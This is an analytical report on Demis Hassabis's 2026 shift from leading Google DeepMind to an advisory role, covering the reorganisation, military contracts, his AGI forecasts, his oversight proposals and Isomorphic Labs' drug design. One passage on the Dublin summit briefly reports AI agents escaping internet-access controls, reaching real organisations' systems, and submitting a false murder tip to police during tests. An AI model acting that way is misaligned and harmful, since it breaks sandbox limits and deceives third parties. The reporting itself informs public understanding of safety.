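The team assesses the risks of AI and its effects on society. It tests models for nuclear, biological and chemical dangers, and studies how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, had seen an internal email and discussions on a staff message board. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* recounts the Journal's finding that some team members feared losing access to the work of Gemini's developers,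 and so no longer knowing which questions to investigate. They also worried about the independence of their research. Several asked to join research teams staying in Google DeepMind, and Google refused.

Google replied that many of its teams work on safety and responsibility, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would help them inform the safety of its models and products. This argument has some merit, because someone who tests products across the whole company may be better placed outside the division that makes the models, and a tester who reports to the developers' boss has a conflict of interest too.

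But Google had made the opposite argument in 2024, when it moved its Responsible AI teams to Google DeepMind to be near the people building the models. Some of the same people may have moved both times, though neither account says so. Google did not explain why being close to the developers had become less important. The destination is also hard to defend on safety grounds. A central testing group would have addressed the conflict of interest, but a division responsible for lobbying has its own reasons to prefer reassuring results.

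The refused requests are the most revealing detail about who had control. These employees wanted to stay in Google DeepMind and join teams there. Blueprint for Free Speech does not report who turned them down, or whether Hassabis or Kavukcuoglu had any influence over the decision.

### Google's reply

A Google spokesperson told Nolan that power was not shifting to Mountain View. The spokesperson said the company remained committed to London, where Hassabis and much of Google DeepMind's leadership would still be based, and that the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu.

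The statements about London have remained true so far. Google had just opened a large new office there, Platform 37, and Hassabis wrote that he would advise the unit's leaders from it. None of the transfers since August amounts to a withdrawal from the city. Moving a team into the corporate structure changes whom its members report to, but they can stay in the same office.

But the engineers who talked to Nolan were mainly worried about who makes the decisions, and the reply is much less convincing on that point. Google has said that Kavukcuoglu has the final say at Google DeepMind, and he and his boss, Pichai, both work in California. Before 5 August, Hassabis had the final say, and he was in London. The spokesperson could fairly have argued that most of the power over Gemini had already moved, leaving little to shift, but that probably would not have reassured the London office.

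Research autonomy is harder to check because Google did not define it. It might mean that Kavukcuoglu can choose research projects without approval from the heads of Search or Cloud, which may well be true. It might also mean that researchers can keep doing work with no obvious product use, but the signs of that are mixed. The August departures made it uncertain whether the freer research under some of Gemini's technical leaders would continue, and the transfer of the responsibility team moved other research out of the unit.

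Ninety people are a small part of Google DeepMind, and a company can reorganise its safety testing without interfering in the rest of its science. But the spokesperson had promised continuity, and the best-documented change since then went against that promise. Google declined to answer Cai's questions about the structural changes and the staff's concerns.

### Whether the transfer cost Hassabis his job

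Most of the evidence that Google took control concerns the lab rather than Hassabis. Google refused DeepMind a separate legal structure, merged it with another group, gathered Gemini's leaders in Mountain View and then began to absorb DeepMind's supporting teams. Cai concludes that the August changes are a "further erosion" of an autonomy that Google had been reducing since 2014. All of this could be true whether Hassabis asked for his new role or was forced into it.

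People who think he was pushed can argue that Google had left him no real choice. By 2026 Gemini was the unit's main work, its leaders were in California, and a Google founder sat beside his deputy. Hassabis did not want to move there. Even if Pichai never asked him to resign, staying on would have meant being responsible for work that others directed from 8,000 kilometres away.

This argument has two difficulties. First, the arrangement had already lasted about a year, and Google had released Gemini 3 under it. If Pichai decided in 2026 that it had to end, something must have changed his mind, and the lab's long history cannot explain what.

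Hassabis's own behaviour also weakens the case. When he objected to Google's control before 2021, he spent years negotiating for independence, and many people inside the company knew about it. Neither Reuters nor Fortune found anyone who described a similar fight in 2025 or 2026. One of Nolan's engineers said that Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis, but didn't say that he had tried to stop it. Perhaps he had learned in 2021 that he could not win. If he gave up for that reason, he still lost something he wanted, but it would be misleading to say that Google took it from him in August 2026.

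This version is therefore right that power moved from the London lab to Google, and it explains more of the record than the late models do. It is weakest on the events of that summer, because its supporters have to assume that Hassabis still wanted the control Google was taking.

### The Pentagon agreement and the union drive

Some people have wondered whether a disagreement over ethics led to the change. Google was publicly arguing with its own staff about military work, and the promise DeepMind's founders had obtained in 2014 was directly at stake.

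In April 2026 Google signed an agreement that lets the US Department of Defense use Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior researchers at Google DeepMind, signed an open letter asking Pichai to reconsider because they were concerned about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon made similar agreements, according to Nolan. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on those two uses, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products. Google's leaders could therefore see that refusing might bring similar consequences.

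By then, the 2014 promise no longer restricted Google much. It covered DeepMind's technology, and since the merger the lab's most important technology has been Gemini, which Google sells to all kinds of customers. Google had also publicly pledged in 2018, after protests over an earlier defence contract called Project Maven, not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed that pledge from its AI Principles in February 2025.

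Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote publicly that the restrictions in the new contract were "meaningless weasel words" and that he felt "incredibly ashamed" of his connection with the lab. Alex Turner, the safety researcher, resigned in June. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he writes that he began his campaign after Department of Homeland Security agents shot and killed people in January and he learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved. He first wanted Google to stop serving those agencies, and then also tried to prevent the military agreement.

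Staff in London also tried to unionise. In 2025 about 300 of them were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union, according to a Financial Times report summarised in AIChief's *DeepMind Employees in London Push to Unionize Amid AI Ethics Fears* (2025). They objected to the removal of the pledge and to Google's work for the Israeli military, including a $1.2 billion cloud contract, and some said they felt "duped". In May 2026, after the Pentagon agreement, a group of London employees made a formal bid for union recognition, the first at a leading AI lab. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, Britain's public conciliation service. The two sides soon disagreed about which staff the union should represent.

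The change of leadership may affect what happens next in the union drive. Employees told Nolan they feared American managers would be less accommodating in the talks. Google said the process was at an early stage and that it would negotiate in good faith.

None of the main reports links Hassabis's move to the military work. Nolan covers both in one article but calls the fight over defence contracts a separate one. Cai does not mention the Pentagon agreement, and neither did Pichai and Hassabis in their messages. The two men were unlikely to bring up the dispute while announcing a friendly handover, so their silence proves little. But anonymous employees, some of whom were angry about the contract, could have raised it with reporters.

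Hassabis's known views also make an ethical break unlikely. In February 2025, he and James Manyika wrote the blog post that announced Google's revised principles and argued that democracies should lead the development of AI. He was publicly defending a change that many of his London staff regarded as a betrayal. He may have had private doubts about the agreement that followed, as many people at Google did, but he expressed none in his farewell message and took a title at the company that had signed it.

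## His work since August on AGI, science and drug discovery

Since August 2026, Hassabis's work at Google has mainly been speaking in public about AGI, which he now expects sooner than he did in the spring, and about the safety standards he thinks it needs. He is still chief executive of Isomorphic Labs, which in November raised $5 billion and gained Merck as a partner. Judging by the public record of these four months, he has real authority at Isomorphic but a mostly public and advisory role at Google, though he may also have influenced Pichai or Kavukcuoglu in private.

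### What "shaping the future of AGI" means

Pichai and Hassabis did not define the phrase in August, but the layout of Pichai's message helps clarify it. Pichai described Hassabis's new job in a passage on "AGI and science" and put Gemini, frontier research and the app in a separate passage on Google DeepMind, under Kavukcuoglu. So the people trying to build AGI at Google work for Kavukcuoglu, while Hassabis is supposed to think about where AGI is heading and how the world should prepare.

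Hassabis wrote that he wanted to "help influence what is to come", a modest ambition for someone who had directed one of the leading labs. He also wrote that people had to get the next steps right "collectively", which fits his view in April that Google was only one of several organisations that would determine how AGI turns out.

Pichai introduced the new role by recalling that Hassabis had described humanity as "standing in the foothills of the singularity". The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI improves itself so fast that people can no longer predict what will follow. Pichai did not say when or where Hassabis made the remark, which must date from before 5 August. Hassabis did not repeat it in his own message, but wrote that AGI felt close.

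### A shorter forecast

Hassabis has brought his forecast forward during 2026, according to a Chinese report, The Paper's *From "three to five years" to "two to three years"* (2026):

- In April he said that AGI was very likely within five years, and that computing capacity was the biggest bottleneck.
- In June, at Stanford, he said three to five years, with a margin of error of no more than one year.
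- In October he told the Wall Street Journal that he expected it in two to three years.

Counting from each interview, he has moved the earliest date from mid-2029 to late 2028 and the latest from mid-2031 to late 2029, so he has mostly stopped expecting the slower outcomes. The change since June is smaller than it sounds, because the October range fits within the June range once his one-year margin is included.

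Kanchwala (2026) notes in *'It's Soon'* that news outlets disagree about Hassabis's earlier figures, and that some report longer periods for what he said at Davos and at the February summit in India.

Hassabis has proposed a demanding test for AGI, which he calls the Einstein Test. Researchers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein had by 1915. The cut-off ensures that the system hasn't already read the answer, but it would also make the test hard to run, because today's models learn from enormous amounts of text, most of it written later.

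This makes his forecast bolder than some that sound similar. Kanchwala mentions that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all tasks within two to three years. A system could meet that description and still be unable to produce a new theory of physics.

The Paper suggests that progress at Isomorphic Labs was one reason for the shorter forecast. Its evidence is the company's funding, trial plans and results in predicting how molecules bind to proteins. These show progress in drug design, but they are weak evidence of when an AI will match people at everything else. In a brief reported explanation, Hassabis told the Journal that he was "updating nearer and nearer".

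At Stanford he had predicted that AGI would have ten times the impact of the industrial revolution at ten times the speed, which would help explain why he wanted to work on it full time. The Journal's magazine named him its technology innovator of 2026, one of seven people it honoured this year, though the award reflects his reputation more than his work since August.

### Proposals for overseeing AI

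Hassabis published his main proposal for AI oversight on 14 July, three weeks before he changed jobs. He called for a US-led AI Standards Body that would vet the most advanced models before release and could slow the industry down if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*).

FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private organisation that oversees American brokerage firms. It writes rules for its members, examines them and can fine them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it. A similar body for AI could hire technical experts and revise its tests faster than a legislature can pass laws. The obvious danger is that it would become too close to the companies it checks. An American body would also have no direct power over Chinese labs, which Hassabis counts among those that matter.

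Nine days later, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued that the industry and the American administration could soon agree on a regulator of this kind, and that its effectiveness would depend on design choices people were making at the time. The article's photograph shows Hassabis at lunch with Donald Trump, Sam Altman and other leaders at the G7 summit in France on 17 June.

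Hassabis began this work while he was running Google DeepMind, when he already had access to heads of government and had a proposal that Washington might take up. His new job may give him more time for it.

His most substantial public appearance since August was at the International AI Summit in Dublin on 14 October. He called the year's hacking incidents involving AI agents "early warning shots", according to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026). He said AI systems were not yet powerful enough to do major damage, but that more serious incidents could follow within a year or two if security did not improve.

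He was talking about real break-ins. Liu (2026), in *Google's chief scientist warns that AI agent attacks are "early warning signals"*, gives several examples:

- OpenAI disclosed in July that agents in one of its internal security tests had got past the controls on their internet access and into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.
- Anthropic reported the same month that Claude models had reached the real systems of three organisations during security evaluations.
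- Four days before the summit, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had submitted a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police during a test. A spam filter caught it.

Hassabis said the industry should learn from the precautions taken in biology and nuclear technology, and that the world would eventually need an international body to set safety standards for AI. InternetUA's *Head of Google DeepMind warns of large-scale AI cyberattacks* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Reuters' coverage, reports that he wanted certification in proportion to the risks, with requirements that could change quickly as the technology did. The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026) reports that he also called for a balance between regulating AI and seizing its opportunities.

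This was close to his July proposal, but he now talked about an international body instead of an American-led one. Perhaps he thinks the United States should build the first version and other countries should join later. Neither Liu nor InternetUA reports how he would combine the two.

More than 400 other scientists had signed a letter calling for similar restrictions. Hassabis had not, according to InternetUA, which does not give his reason. An Alphabet executive has to consider whether people will read his signature as a commitment by the company, so the missing signature is weak evidence that he disagreed with the letter.

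A week after the summit, the Journal published Hassabis's remark that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". He had argued against making rules before people understood the technology better. Kanchwala thinks this position is hard to reconcile with Hassabis's warning in Dublin.

He could reasonably hold both views. A law that fixes detailed requirements may be out of date within a year, whereas the body he described could change its tests. But waiting is risky if, as he forecasts, AGI arrives in 2028 or 2029. Governments would then have perhaps two or three years to agree on a standards body, staff it and persuade rival labs to submit their models, and they would have to start before they understood the technology well. Hassabis told the Journal that talking about AI's risks was not enough without offering workable solutions, and the hard part of his own solution is getting governments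 to act in time.

### Influence inside Google

Liu does not report that Hassabis promised in Dublin to submit Gemini to outside certification. Hassabis no longer has the authority to do so alone. Kavukcuoglu has the final say at Google DeepMind, so Hassabis would first have to convince him or Pichai. If Google did adopt outside certification and credited Hassabis with it, that would be good evidence that his advice affects decisions.

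Google's reorganisation of its responsibility staff suggests that his remit is narrow. Three people told Cai that Hassabis, as chair, would focus on long-term questions such as how AI could change society. Later in August, Google decided to move its responsibility team, which works on much the same subject, to global affairs. Hassabis may not have wanted to manage another 90 people just after giving up a much larger organisation, but the decision still puts the staff who work on his subject under someone else.

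Outside Google, his change of job does not seem to have reduced his standing much. The Irish Times called him the chair of Google DeepMind, but InternetUA called him its head, and The Paper still called him its chief executive eleven weeks after he gave up the post. The last two are small mistakes by outlets far from London and California, but they suggest that many people still think he speaks for the lab. He can use that to get attention for a standards body, as long as the governments he addresses do not mind that someone else decides when Google releases its models.

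### Science across Alphabet

As Alphabet's chief scientist, Hassabis could work across the company in ways that the head of one lab cannot, by choosing a few problems for Google DeepMind, Google Research and Isomorphic Labs to work on together, getting them to share data and models, and advising Pichai on which long-term projects should get scarce chips. He would need Pichai's support for any of this, because the August messages gave him no research programme or budget of his own.

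In October, Hassabis's reported remarks on science were mainly about what he hopes to do once AGI exists. He told the Journal he would like to work out "the next level" of physics with an AGI system and some great human scientists. He expects most people to feel the benefits of AI first through their health, and said he saw no insurmountable obstacle to curing cancer.

These hopes follow from an old slogan he repeated in the interview: "Step one, solve intelligence. Step two, solve everything else." Someone who believes this and expects AGI in two to three years has less reason to start a ten-year programme on a single scientific problem. Google DeepMind made a similar choice in July, when it broke up the AlphaFold team and turned to general models. Hassabis may therefore think that AGI strategy is the most useful work a chief scientist can do, even if it doesn't look much like science.

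Kavukcuoglu oversees Google DeepMind's frontier research, and Hassabis advises on it. Hassabis deserves credit for building the lab, but his title alone does not justify crediting him with what it discovers now.

### From a protein's shape to a drug

Isomorphic Labs is where Hassabis can most directly turn AI into medicine. Most drugs work by attaching to a protein in the body and changing what it does. A protein is a long chain of small units called amino acids, folded into a particular shape, and a drug molecule has to fit somewhere on that shape. Isomorphic uses AI to do more of the search for a suitable molecule on a computer:

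1. **Choose a target.** Scientists look for a protein whose activity contributes to a disease.
2. **Predict its shape.** AlphaFold 2 showed that an AI model could do this from the sequence of amino acids alone.
3. **Predict how a molecule sits on it.** AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and Isomorphic developed together, models a protein along with DNA, RNA or a small molecule such as a possible drug.
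4. **Estimate how tightly the molecule binds.** A molecule can fit a protein and still fall off too easily to be useful. Isomorphic's newer system, the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine, or IsoDDE, estimates the strength of the bond, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026).
5. **Improve the molecule.** The system proposes changes, scores the new versions and repeats the process. It also has to consider whether the molecule will dissolve, get into cells and avoid poisoning the patient.
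6. **Make the best candidates.** Chemists synthesise a small number of them and test them in the laboratory.

The fourth step is difficult because small errors in the binding energy cause large errors in the predicted binding strength. Chemists express binding strength as the dissociation constant, the concentration of free drug at which half of the protein molecules have a drug molecule attached, so a lower constant means tighter binding. The constant depends exponentially on the binding energy. At body temperature, an error of about 1.4 kilocalories per mole in the energy makes the predicted constant wrong by a factor of ten.

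The main attraction is the number of molecules to search. Xinzhiyuan's *Hassabis's protégé hands in his results* (2026), an effusive Chinese account of the company's five-year review, reports that around 10^60 small molecules might in theory be drugs. Drug companies usually screen physical collections of between 100,000 and a billion compounds, which is at most one part in 10^51 of that total.

Max Jaderberg, Isomorphic's president, wrote in the review that IsoDDE can search this space and design promising molecules in days, while the traditional process takes years. The system uses what it has learned about chemistry to focus on promising regions rather than examine all 10^60 molecules, so the result depends on how good its predictions are in those regions.

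### How good the predictions are

The latest detailed results date from 10 February 2026, six months before Hassabis changed jobs. Isomorphic Labs reported in *The Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine unlocks a new frontier beyond AlphaFold* (2026) that its drug design engine, IsoDDE, more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a difficult test of predicting how proteins and small molecules fit together. The test measured generalisation, or how well a model handles cases unlike its training data. This is the right thing to measure because a new drug is often unlike anything in the existing data.

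Other scientists cannot easily find out why it does better. The company does not plan to reveal its method, according to Scientific American, which quotes Jaderberg attributing the results to computing power, data and algorithms. Diego del Alamo, a computational biologist at Takeda Pharmaceuticals, pointed out that Isomorphic may have had access to its partners' private data, and that nobody outside the company knows how much this helped. If the data made most of the difference, a competitor with good industry partners might catch up quickly.

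In a blog post on the limits of AI drug design, Dubach gives two reasons to think IsoDDE is a real advance. It can model how a protein changes shape as a drug attaches to it, and it can find hidden binding sites, including one on the protein cereblon that took experimenters 15 years to discover. Such sites might allow medicines to act on proteins that researchers had thought drugs couldn't attach to.

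None of this shows that a drug will help anyone. Researchers have to confirm in the laboratory that the molecule binds as predicted and has the intended effect in living cells. They then test it in animals to check for harmful effects and learn how the body absorbs the drug and gets rid of it. In people, the first phase of trials mostly tests safety and dosage, the second tests for signs that the drug works, and the third compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group.

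Many drugs fail in the second phase, and perfectly predicting binding would not prevent every failure. A molecule may attach to its target as intended and still not help the patient, because the protein mattered less to the disease than scientists had believed. Dubach therefore thinks better design may make drug development only somewhat cheaper and faster. He considers it plausible but unproven that models like IsoDDE will also get more drugs through the second phase.

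### Money and partners

Isomorphic has raised $7.7 billion in three rounds: $600 million in March 2025, $2.1 billion in May 2026 and $5 billion on 17 November. It declined to disclose its valuation.

Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital led the latest round, according to *Isomorphic Labs announces $5 Billion Series C funding* (2026). Andreessen Horowitz joined as a new investor. All the existing investors put in more money, including Alphabet, the British government's Sovereign AI Fund, and Temasek, Singapore's state investment company. Two of the others, GV and CapitalG, are Alphabet's own investment funds, so some of the $7.7 billion came from within Alphabet.

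The company plans to spend the money on better models, preparations for clinical trials and research into how diseases work. The disease research could help with the problem Dubach describes, because better knowledge of a disease should help scientists choose the right protein.

Isomorphic Labs already had partnerships with Novartis, Eli Lilly and Johnson & Johnson. These agreements could be worth billions of pounds, according to Scientific American, though drug companies usually pay most of such sums only if a project succeeds. The most recent, with Johnson & Johnson, dates from 20 January 2026, according to the company's list of announcements.

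Merck (MSD outside the United States and Canada) joined them on 19 November. Merck and Isomorphic will look for small molecules that act on one cancer target, according to Dow Jones' *Merck, Isomorphic Labs Enter Strategic Research Collaboration* (2026). Isomorphic will design the molecules. Merck will provide data for the design engine and be responsible for testing, manufacturing and selling any resulting drug.

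The deal shows that another large drug company thinks the technology is worth trying. It is weaker evidence that the technology works, since Merck has committed to only one target and can stop if the molecules aren't good enough. The deal also gives Isomorphic access to more private data, which del Alamo suspected was its advantage.

### The first human trials

Isomorphic is late with its first human trials. In July 2025 Colin Murdoch, then its president, told Fortune (2025) that testing drugs in people was the "next big milestone" and that the company was getting close. Isomorphic had hoped to begin trials by the end of 2025 but later moved the goal to the end of 2026, according to AiSeek's *Isomorphic Labs partners with MSD to apply AI-driven drug design to oncology* (2026).

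In October The Paper cited a Pharma Letter report that several of Isomorphic's drug candidates for cancer and immune diseases had reached the studies required before a company can apply to run a clinical trial. Isomorphic planned to submit its first application and start its first trial by the end of the year.

Isomorphic was vaguer in its November funding announcement. It wrote that positive results from preclinical work, which comes before any tests in people, were "setting the stage for clinical entry", but it gave no date.

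The end of 2026 is now a tight deadline. In the United States, a company normally has to wait 30 days after the Food and Drug Administration receives its application before giving a new drug to anyone. To start an American trial by 31 December, Isomorphic would normally have had to apply by about 1 December. It may have applied without announcing it, or it may plan to hold the trial in a country with different rules.

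The delay is a reason for caution about the company's promises of speed, though delays of a year are common in drug development and do not mean that the molecules are bad. IsoDDE can shorten the design of a molecule from years to days, but the safety studies that follow still take months. Hassabis was chief executive when the company set its first target date and when it missed that date, so the delay cannot be blamed on a predecessor.

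### What changed at Isomorphic after August

Hassabis told staff in August that he would be "leaning into" his role at Isomorphic to speed up its work. Since then the company has completed the $5 billion round and signed the agreement with Merck. Much of what made those deals possible, including the May funding, IsoDDE and the earlier partnerships, was in place before he changed jobs.

He may well have helped to close both deals. A Nobel laureate with more time to meet investors is useful to a company raising money, and the November round was more than twice as large as the one in May. But the company also expected to begin human trials soon, and investors might have put in the money anyway. The funding announcement quotes Hassabis as founder and chief executive and does not mention that he had recently given up running Google DeepMind.

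It is also unclear how much of Isomorphic's daily management Hassabis does. Max Jaderberg became president on 1 January 2026, after building the company's approach to AI from its beginning, according to *Isomorphic Labs to appoint Max Jaderberg as President* (Isomorphic Labs, 2025). Jaderberg wrote the five-year review and explains the technology to the press. Hassabis may have divided the work at Isomorphic much as he once did at Google DeepMind, with a trusted deputy in charge of the models.

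But Jaderberg is still his deputy. If the two disagree about which drug to test first or how to spend the new money, Hassabis can decide, subject to the company's board. He could once do the same when he and Kavukcuoglu disagreed about Gemini.
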